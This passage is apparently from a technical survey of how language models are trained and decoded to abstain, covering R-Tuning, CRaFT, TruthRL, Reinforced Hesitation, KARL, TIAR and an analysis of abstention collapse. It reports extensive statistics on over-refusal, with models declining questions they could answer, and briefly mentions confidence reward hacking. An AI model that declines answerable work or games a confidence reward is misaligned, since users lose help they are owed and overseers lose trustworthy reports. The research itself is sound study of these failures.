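The second result holds because a developer who chooses an abstention rate only needs the estimates to be in the right order, while setting r⊥ directly also requires accurate values. The probe's values were somewhat miscalibrated. For example, if the probe gives 0.35 when the true chance is 0.28, a threshold of 0.3 lets the model continue when it should abstain.

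Random noise is also a fairly mild test. A probe might consistently overrate one type of problem, and the model would then keep answering those problems wrongly even if the rule worked well on others. The test across maths sets partly addresses this, but both sets contain well-posed problems with a single checkable answer.

### Statistical early stopping

Xie and colleagues count phrases of doubt in written reasoning to detect ill-posed questions. The probe in *Knowing When to Quit* instead estimates whether the model will succeed, so a hard but well-posed problem might trigger the probe but not the phrase counter.

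Xie and colleagues offer two stopping rules, both calibrated on the model's reasoning about well-posed problems. The first compares the number of phrases with the number expected. If the gap between phrases on well-posed problems averages μ tokens with a standard deviation of σ, and N phrases have appeared after t tokens, the test statistic is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 1,000 tokens the expected count is 5, so a count of 12 gives Z ≈ 3.1. If a 5% limit on false stops is spread over ten checks, the cutoff is about 2.6, so the program stops the model. The formula treats the gaps as independent, which is only roughly true of written reasoning, so the limit is approximate.

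The second rule, Maxwise, uses phrase density, the number of phrases per token. For each calibration problem, the program records the highest density at any check, then sets the threshold near the top of these peaks. With 199 calibration problems and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 190th smallest peak. If a new well-posed question comes from the same source as the calibration problems, the chance of stopping it wrongly is at most 5%.

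This guarantee holds even if the phrase count is a poor measure of uncertainty. In that case, the program will miss many ill-posed questions, but it will still keep false stops within the limit. The guarantee for dynamic value-thresholding covers expected reward instead, and it requires an exact V.

Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on GSM8K and tested them on four sets of maths problems, three of which differ from GSM8K. The table shows averages over 12 reasoning models.

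| Test set | False stops, first rule | Correct stops, first rule | False stops, Maxwise | Correct stops, Maxwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 3.8% | 69.8% | 5.4% | 70.9% |
| UMWP | 2.9% | 46.8% | 5.5% | 48.7% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 71.2% | 3.2% | 73.4% |
| MMLU (maths) | 0.8% | 66.4% | 2.6% | 75.3% |

False stops stayed near or below 5%, even though the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the unfamiliar sets. The rules caught fewer ill-posed questions on UMWP because many solutions there ended before the first check at 250 tokens. On ill-posed questions, stopping early cut token use by 38% to 70%, depending on the rule and the test set.

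A simple limit on reasoning length did much worse. It wrongly stopped 20.7% of the well-posed MiP problems, which need longer solutions than GSM8K problems do.

Xie and colleagues also tested a probe trained to recognise ill-posed questions from a model's activations. On Qwen3-14B, it wrongly stopped 6% of well-posed GSM-MC problems and 41% of well-posed MMLU problems, compared with 4% and 6% for Maxwise. However, the probe caught more of the ill-posed MMLU questions (95% against 86%). Its false stops on MMLU are a reason for caution about the probe in *Knowing When to Quit*. That probe transferred well between two maths sets, but it has a different training target and hasn't been tested on a change like the one from GSM-MC to MMLU.

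Counting phrases can't detect uncertainty that the model doesn't write down. To estimate how much the text reveals, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on reasoning from the test sets, including ill-posed examples. Their two rules caught about 82% and 85% as many ill-posed questions as that classifier. Unlike the probes, the rules work on commercial models whose activations are hidden, if the developer can read and interrupt the reasoning.

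## Training with "I don't know" labels and abstention rewards

Decoding rules rely on what a model has already learned. Training can also teach the model which questions to decline, either with examples that end in "I don't know" or with a reward for abstaining. Researchers tried examples first, in 2023, and the resulting over-refusal explains much of the later interest in rewards.

### Relabelling the questions a model fails

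Fine-tuning a model on facts it never learned can teach it to guess, a problem that SEAL also addresses. To avoid this, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer every training question once and checks the answers automatically. The main version then trains the model on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" for questions the model got right and "I am unsure" for the rest. The trained model therefore always answers and then says whether it is sure. A variant replaces the answers to the questions the model got wrong with an expression of uncertainty, so the model learns to abstain instead.

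After R-Tuning, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-7B declined 95% to 99% of the questions in three datasets containing only unanswerable questions, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that declined every question would have scored 100% on these datasets.

One answer per question is a crude test of what a model knows, because a model with an even chance of being right gets either label by luck. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) instead sample several answers, such as ten, and treat a question as known if the share of right answers reaches a threshold. Another version trains on every sampled answer but replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know". If nine of ten answers are right, the model trains on those nine and on one "I don't know", so the labels reflect its chance of being right.

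The labelling threshold implies a wrong-answer penalty λ, even if the developer never chooses one. By Chow's rule, labelling a question as known when at least half of the model's answers are right implies λ = 1, and requiring nine out of ten implies λ = 9.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, went further in their main experiments and counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. About 45% of the TriviaQA test questions met this standard. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to give its own correct answers to known questions and a fixed refusal to all others. They also tried labels made by testing two other models, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

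| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Declined, known | Declined, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 28.6 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 3.3 | 27.7 | 50.7 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.9 | 1.7 | 36.4 | 53.1 |

Even when trained on its own labels, the model declined about 43% of the questions it knew. It declined more of them when trained on another model's labels, which is consistent with such labels teaching a model to decline questions for reasons unrelated to its own knowledge. However, the other models' data also contained more refusals, which could explain some of the increase.

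Cheng and colleagues recovered many of the lost answers with preference tuning. They trained the model to prefer a right answer to a refusal on known questions, and a refusal to a wrong answer on unknown ones. Right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while correct refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. Their main score, the sum of these two percentages, rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. This scoring favors cautious models, because they get full credit for declining a question that the original model answered correctly nine times out of ten.

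Yang and colleagues measure the damage more directly with an over-conservativeness score, which is the share of the original model's correctly answered questions that the trained model declines to answer.

### Why the labels go stale

The labels are based on what the model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in three of ten attempts, so the developer labels the question "I don't know". Partway through training, the model might get it right in seven of ten attempts, but the label still trains it to decline.

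Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, then checked the ones it had failed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model's probability for the correct option rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5, though this figure includes rises too small to change the answer. The effect was weaker on TriviaQA, where 12% to 23% of the failed questions improved, depending on the number of fine-tuning examples.

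They identify a second cause of over-refusal, which would remain even if the model never changed. Two questions can be almost indistinguishable to the model but have opposite labels, because the model could answer only one of them. Training on both makes it harder for the model to learn which questions to decline.

The CRaFT method removes questions that the model failed but improved on during the trial fine-tuning. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on MMLU, per 100 questions.

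| Training data | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.8 | 33.1 | under 1 |
| Relabelled by correctness alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a fix for over-refusal, but here it made the model decline more questions and get fewer right than simple relabelling did. CRaFT still does better on their summary score, which is the share of right answers minus λ times the share of wrong ones. They set λ to the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, about 2 here. CRaFT scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.9, because it removed more wrong answers than right ones. Both relabelled datasets contained four refusals for every answer, which may itself encourage caution.

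### Scoring an abstention against other attempts

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels, because the value of abstaining depends on how well the model is answering at that moment. TruthRL, which first appeared in September 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, apply this reward with GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same question. At each step:

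1. The model writes a group of G responses to a question.
2. Another language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and the program assigns the rewards.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward r and divides by the standard deviation s.
4. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The score in step 3 is

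score = (r − average reward) / s

If the group has R right answers and W wrong ones, the average reward is (R − W)/G. An abstention has a reward of 0, so its score is

(0 − (R − W)/G) / s = (W − R) / (G × s)

An abstention therefore scores above the group average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The number of abstentions affects the size of the score but not its sign.

For example, a group of eight responses with 1 right answer, 3 abstentions and 4 wrong answers has an average reward of −0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.70. The last column shows the scores under a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 to everything except a right answer.

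| Response | Number | TruthRL reward | TruthRL score | Score with right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.65 |
| Abstention | 3 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.38 |

Under TruthRL, the right answer gets the largest boost, and the abstentions get a smaller one. With the right-or-wrong reward, an abstention scores below the group's average if the group contains a right answer. If there is none, every response has the same reward and the group has no effect on training. This reward can therefore only make abstention less likely, and when Wei and colleagues tried it, abstentions quickly fell to almost zero.

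In effect, TruthRL applies Chow's rule at λ = 1, with the group's success rate in place of the true probability. That estimate stays up to date, but it is noisy. If the model attempts five answers and each has a 60% chance of being right, wrong answers will outnumber right ones about 32% of the time, and those groups will push the model towards abstaining. Over many groups, the average push is still towards answering.

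Wei and colleagues say that any group with both an abstention and a right answer penalises abstaining. This isn't always true, since the abstentions in the example score above average even though the group contains a right answer. Wei and colleagues did find that abstentions became rarer in such groups during training, as one would expect if right answers usually outnumbered wrong ones there.

In a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, abstaining always scores above average. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that such groups were the most common mixed groups containing an abstention early in training. This can push a model towards declining every question.

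### Results with and without retrieved documents

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results per 100 CRAG questions with those pages available.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 47% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 49% |
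| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 26% |

TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers by almost eight percentage points, so the model must have improved at answering as well as at abstaining. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it produced 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.18.

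The gains were smaller for larger models. TruthRL raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones by 32 points for this model, 11 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two larger models started from higher scores.

The grader matters as much as the reward. When a simple rule-based check replaced the language-model judge, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. This is probably because such a check rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, which lowers R and raises W, so abstaining scores above average too often.

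### How labels and rewards compare

The R-Tuning in the table differs from the original method. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all of them were wrong. This rule is about as lenient as possible, but it could still produce a very cautious model. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B without retrieved documents, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

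| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 73% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 54% |
| TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 41% |

TruthRL got almost twice as many questions right as R-Tuning, with only 1.6 more wrong answers per 100. R-Tuning would score higher only if λ were above about 5.5. TruthRL answered more questions, so these figures alone don't show how the two would rank at equal coverage.

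Much of the difference comes from CRAG, the dataset both models were trained on. TruthRL answered more CRAG questions correctly (24.9% against 14.5%) and far fewer incorrectly (8.7% against 21.9%). On Natural Questions and on MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions, R-Tuning scored slightly higher at λ = 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, TruthRL scored higher on all four datasets.

In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. On that set, R-Tuning gave 24.8% right and 18.4% wrong answers, while TruthRL gave 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. TruthRL also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on TriviaQA and on a set of biomedical questions. It still got fewer Natural Questions right than the original model, which answered 38.7% correctly with a prompt alone.

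The clearest problem with labels appeared on unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the original model got 83.0% right. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems and got only 2.4% right, while the TruthRL model declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. R-Tuning had apparently taught the model a general habit of declining, even on problems it could solve.

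Adding fixed labels to TruthRL made it perform worse. In one version, Wei and colleagues gave abstentions a full point on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. On CRAG, the share of right answers minus wrong ones fell from 37.2% to 32.7%. They attribute the drop to labels going out of date as the model trained, and their tests of preference tuning support this. Training on a fixed set of preferences scored 6.8%. Rebuilding the set after each round raised the score to 28.0% by the third round, but it fell to 19.0% in the fourth.

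### Changing the value of an abstention

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards other than 0. If the reward for abstaining is r, with right and wrong answers still worth 1 and −1, an abstention scores above average when

R / (R + W) < (1 + r) / 2

The left-hand side is the share of attempted answers that are correct. The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, again on CRAG with web pages.

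| Abstention reward | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 works best, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, with about 51.6 points per 100 questions against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

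Reinforced Hesitation, a method from November 2025, adjusts the wrong-answer penalty instead. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use the penalty rule itself as the training reward, so a wrong answer costs λ points. An abstention then scores above the group average when λW is greater than R, or equivalently when

R / (R + W) < λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is Chow's threshold. In the group of eight, one of the five attempted answers is right, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when the penalty is above 0.25. TruthRL is the case where λ = 1. Mohamadi and colleagues show that an abstention reward of r is equivalent to a penalty of (1 + r)/(1 − r), so the rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 in the table correspond to penalties of 1/3 and 3.

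They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1 to 5 reduced wrong answers to a few percent or less. The penalised models abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, which suggests that they learned to recognise puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

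Higher penalties increased the risk of excessive abstention. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles early in training before that rate fell to about 10%. At λ = 20, it eventually declined everything.

The trade-off was more gradual on the harder problems in MATH, the set of competition problems. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B, per 100 problems:

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
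|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 11.4% |
| λ = 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.7% |
| λ = 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 4.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost one right answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed only 3.5 more wrong answers and lost about 25 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer deserves a penalty of more than about 7 points. Mohamadi and colleagues scored each model at five different penalties. The model trained with the matching penalty did best at three of them, and the results were close at the other two.

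Training one model that is given the penalty in its prompt takes less compute than training a separate model for each penalty, but that model's abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the prompted model. The prompted model may have treated the changing penalty mostly as noise.

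Reinforced Hesitation also worked on medical questions, including a test set the model hadn't trained on. Like TruthRL, it relies on questions whose answers a program or another model can check, so its reward doesn't teach a model to name missing information.

### Routing and retrying after an abstention

An abstention can also trigger a fallback. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their models in a cascade, from the one trained at λ = 10 down through 5, 2, 1 and 0. Each question passes to the next model only if the current one abstains. The most cautious models go first because they are right most often when they answer.

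The cascade solved 88.1% of the logic puzzles, with an average of 2.2 model calls per puzzle, while the λ = 0 model alone solved about 84%. The table compares several options on MATH.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 model alone | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 1 |
| λ = 1 model alone | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Cascade without the λ = 0 model | 88.5 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 1.53 |
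| Full cascade | 90.0 | 10.0 | under 1 | 1.58 |

The full cascade used about a tenth of the calls and came close to the 91.1% that the λ = 0 model reached by majority vote over 16 answers. But the shorter cascade, which runs four models instead of one, barely improved on the λ = 1 model alone. It gained about 0.9 right answers and added 0.6 wrong ones.

Retrying needs only one model, which may solve a problem it first declined because sampling can produce different reasoning on each attempt. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the λ = 1 model try each logic puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remaining responses, mostly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised right answers from 87.6% to 90.3%, with an average of 1.43 calls.

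Repeated attempts also weaken the caution a model learns from the penalty. A model that declines a question 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of answering at least once in 64 independent attempts. Developers who want to keep wrong answers rare should therefore limit retries.

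## How abstention rewards can lead a model to decline everything

When the penalty for wrong answers was large enough, one of the puzzle-solving models in the previous section ended up declining every puzzle. Che and colleagues explain how training can lead to this result even when the model can answer many questions correctly and would earn points for doing so.

### Why nothing pulls the model back

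Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v))

where v is a score that the network computes from the question. A v of 2 gives an 88% chance of answering, and a v of −5 gives 0.7%.

If answering is worth m = (1 + λ)q − λ points on average, the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of that reward, which is σ′(v) × m = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × m. The slope is tiny when the model almost never answers, because a model that doesn't answer gets no feedback on its answers.

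Developers usually add a KL anchor, a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. One would expect its pull to get stronger as the model drifts. It does contain a term that grows with the drift, but the same shrinking factor multiplies that term too:

change in v ∝ σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the starting score and β is the strength of the anchor.

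Suppose a model trains on 100 questions with λ = 4.5, so Chow's threshold is 0.82. It has a 0.25 chance of being right on 80 of them and a 0.95 chance on the other 20. It should answer the 20 easy questions, which earn 0.725 points each on average, and decline the rest, which lose 3.125 each. If all 100 questions share a single v, however, training responds only to the average, which is −2.355. With β = 0.01 and a starting answer rate of 88%, the forces are:

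| v | Answer rate | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.25 | 0 | −2.07 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.59 | 0.005 | −1.18 |
| −5 | 0.7% | −0.016 | 0.0005 | −0.016 |
| −10 | 0.005% | −0.0001 | 0.000005 | −0.0001 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward curve sees steady improvement while coverage falls toward zero. The best policy would earn 0.145 points per question, but the model's average reward approaches zero.

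The answer rate p approaches zero slowly. When answers are rare, p is about exp(v), and by the formula above (ignoring the anchor), 1/p grows by |m| per unit of training time t. So p is about 1/(|m|t), and the average reward is about −1/t. Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for a richer model, up to logarithmic factors.

The anchor also penalizes declining everything only slightly. In the example, the full penalty is β × log(1/(1 − 0.88)), or about 0.02 points, against a gain of 2.07. The effects of the reward and the anchor eventually balance, but Che and colleagues put the answer rate at that point around 10⁻¹³ in one case with β = 0.01. KL divergence is asymmetric, and measuring it in the opposite direction would make the penalty for never answering infinite, but standard reinforcement learning for language models doesn't measure it that way.

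### The conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues' collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the models they analyse.

The first is that answering every question loses points on average, meaning the model's average chance of being right is below Chow's threshold. Otherwise, training pushes the model towards answering on average. In one simulation the average chance was 0.55, and training collapsed at λ = 4.5 but not at λ = 1, where the threshold is 0.5. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar boundary with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, and no run collapsed when answering at that accuracy earned more on average than the fixed reward for "I don't know".

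The second condition is that the questions share a bounded readout, the last step that turns the network's internal signal into v. In Che and colleagues' model, the readout is v = aφ + b, where φ depends on the question but stays between 0 and 1, and b is the same for every question. Losses on hard questions lower b, which also lowers the answer rate on easy ones. If each question had its own v, the easy questions would have a positive m and their answer rate would rise. In a simulation of that case, the trained policy matched Chow's rule on every question tested.

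Because of the bound, the scores of two questions can't differ by more than the size of a. The model has to increase a to answer the easy questions again. Once answers are rare, a grows only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery is possible but very late. In one simulation at λ = 4.5, the average reward became positive after about 11,500 units of training time, but greedy decoding still declined everything until somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000. A version with an unbounded readout recovered the best policy by about 10,000.

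The third condition is that abstention is a discrete action. If the model must always answer and reports its confidence instead of abstaining, its answer rate cannot fall to zero, and the training signal no longer contains the factor σ′(v).

### How normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO, the training method that TruthRL uses, adds a separate problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer with reward r. The average is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's score is

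(r − r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = ±√7

A right answer scores 2.65 and a wrong one −2.65 whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 9, because the size of the penalty cancels out. Averaged over many such groups, the push towards answering is proportional to 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above 1/2.

At λ = 4.5, the developer intended the model to answer only when its chance of success is above 0.82. On questions that the model rarely answers, however, training on normalised scores favours answering whenever that chance is above 0.5. Answering a question with a 0.7 chance of success loses 0.65 points on average, yet training still favours answering it, which produces the wrong answers the penalty was meant to prevent.

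The distortion applies when most groups contain at most one answer. When a large group contains many answers, normalisation changes how strongly training pushes the answer rate, but not in which direction. For questions between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore lowers a high answer rate and raises a very low one. If each question has its own v, the rate settles on the order of 1/G, where G is the group size. A developer who changes G from 8 to 64 would therefore change how often the model answers these questions, perhaps without realising it.

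Normalisation doesn't stop the collapse, because questions the model has less than a 0.5 chance of answering correctly still push it towards abstaining. Groups that contain only abstentions have no effect on training, and at an answer rate of 0.1% they make up 99.2% of groups of eight responses. Discarding these groups and sampling new ones makes each training step more effective, but it doesn't stop the collapse either, because Che and colleagues prove that the expected push from the reward is the same per response generated.

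### Experiments on 1.5B and 7B models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues first trained only a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When answers were rare, the normalised push was the same at λ = 1, 4 and 9, as predicted. When they quadrupled the group size, the answer rate at which this regime began fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

They then fine-tuned the whole model on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The mixture resembled the example above. For 80% of the questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and for the other 20%, it was right at least 90% of the time. The first token had to be an answer symbol or a refusal symbol, and a refusal ended the response. They chose a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the normalisation problem couldn't cause a collapse.

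The results below are for 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, across three runs.

| Measure | Before training | After 10 steps | After 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of answering | 1.000 | 0.008 or less | 0.00002 or less |
| Share right when forced to answer | 96% | 95–97% | 94% |

The model could still answer correctly. Che and colleagues forced it to answer each of the 500 questions 256 times at several checkpoints. For 432 to 461 of the questions, they could be statistically confident that its accuracy stayed above Chow's threshold throughout.

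In an ablation, three paired runs omitted the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the anchor and the random numbers. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three, so the signal from the hard questions had caused the model to decline the easy ones too. At the end of the collapsed runs, the training signal from the reward was zero and the signal from the gate's anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward signal in a paired run was 108.

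The 7-billion-parameter model abstained more often from the start. When offered the option, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 more. The probability then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943, ending with a median of 1.0 but a mean of 0.65, so the model still declined some questions it could answer. This late recovery fits the theory but comes from a single run.

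### Limits, and why TruthRL didn't collapse

The experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but Che and colleagues built the data to meet their first condition by a wide margin. They tested one model family on short questions, with a forced choice at the first token.

Che and colleagues extend their theory from a simple gate to whole responses only for models in which separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals. An ordinary Transformer uses one decoder for both, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The models they fine-tuned are ordinary Transformers, so there is experimental evidence that such models collapse, but no proof.

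They see no contradiction with TruthRL, which reduced wrong answers without making the model decline everything. TruthRL uses λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing. At λ = 1, a collapse also requires average accuracy below 50%, and they suggest that accuracy may not be that low on training data with retrieved documents. Llama-3.1-8B with web pages fits this suggestion, since it gave more right answers than wrong ones before training.

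This explanation fits less well where no documents were available. Qwen2.5-7B started with nearly three wrong answers for every right one on the test questions, yet after TruthRL it declined 68.5% of the questions rather than all of them. The model may have been able to separate easy questions from hard ones quickly enough to avoid declining everything, or training may have ended too early to tell whether it would.

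Gao and colleagues used TruthRL's reward to train Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions without documents. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon declined 100% of them. With larger batches, it did not decline everything, but its accuracy still dropped early in training. The model abstained in ordinary words, so the problem isn't limited to setups that force a choice between two symbols.

### Training a confidence report instead

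To avoid this problem, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. As in Damani and colleagues' method, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c. The software applies Chow's threshold only when people use the model.

The confidence needs a strictly proper scoring rule. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives the usual definition: the expected score is highest only when the reported probability equals the true one. The Brier score is the standard example, written here so that higher is better:

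score = 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 0.3 chance of being right, it scores 0.79 on average by reporting 0.3, 0.70 by reporting 0 and 0.43 by reporting 0.9.

The slope of the expected score is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the model's answer is correct and c is its reported confidence. This slope doesn't depend on how often the model answers, so it doesn't shrink just because c is near 0 or 1. If the model reports zero confidence on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the slope is 1.9, which pushes the reported confidence back up.

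A Brier score alone would reward a model for answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, a trick Kalai and colleagues warned about. A model that is right with probability q and honestly reports q earns 1 − q + q² on average, which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 1 at q = 0. Che and colleagues therefore add α points for a right answer and show that α must be greater than 1 to reward improvement at every level of accuracy and confidence. Damani and colleagues' earlier reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it, corresponds to α = 1. At that value, the reward for becoming more accurate falls to zero when accuracy and confidence are both zero.

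*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates that models can exploit such rewards on practical datasets through "confidence reward hacking."

Che and colleagues used α = 2 on the same mixture of questions. The 7B figures come from one run, and the 1.5B ranges come from three runs.

| Measure | 1.5B, start | 1.5B, end | 7B, end |
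|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at Chow's threshold | 47% | 78–81% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 43% | 69% | 94% |
| Average squared error of the confidence | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

All three measures improved, whereas the penalty rule had made both models stop answering. But the 1.5B model still withheld about a fifth of the answers on questions it usually got right. A small added layer estimated the model's confidence from its internal activations, and Che and colleagues think this layer was the limiting factor. They didn't test confidence stated in words, which a study they cite found to reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is correct.

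A simulation also tested whether the proper scoring rule was enough by itself. Every confidence below a threshold of 0.75 received the same score, which left no training signal in that range. The reported confidence drifted to 0.7499 and stayed there. So the repair works because the signal never disappears, and a scoring rule with a flat region can bring back the original problem.

### Rewards that adapt to the question

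Other researchers keep abstention in training but change its value as the model learns. Gao and colleagues designed KARL to counter the early groups of wrong answers and abstentions that push a model towards declining everything. Its reward depends on whether the group contains a right answer:

| Group of responses | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
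| None is right | – | −1 | 1 |

This reward discourages guessing far less than TruthRL's does. If the model has only a 0.09 chance of answering a question correctly, more than half of its groups of eight attempts will still contain at least one right answer, and the reward penalises abstaining in those groups.

KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half of the data uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect on training. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all the data. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on Natural Questions, per 100 questions.

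| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |

The adaptive reward alone did little better than TruthRL's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the first stage. Compared with TruthRL's reward, the full method gives 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile if λ is below 1.5. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Training on easy questions also failed, as the model then declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

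Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, leave TruthRL's reward alone and adjust the abstention's score after normalisation. They add

k × (1 − 2p̂)

where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right and k sets the strength, normally 1. In the previous section's group with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, p̂ is 0.2, so an abstention's score rises from 0.54 to 1.14. Changing the reward itself would also have altered the group's average and weakened the signal for right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried that, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

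TIAR's gains over TruthRL are small. In a single training run of 20 steps, it had a higher abstention F1 score on 17 of 31 test sets and nearly the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). The comparison doesn't really test whether TIAR fixes collapse, since the TruthRL model hadn't collapsed. The adjustment still changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, and on hard questions it pushes the model harder towards abstaining, which could speed up a collapse.

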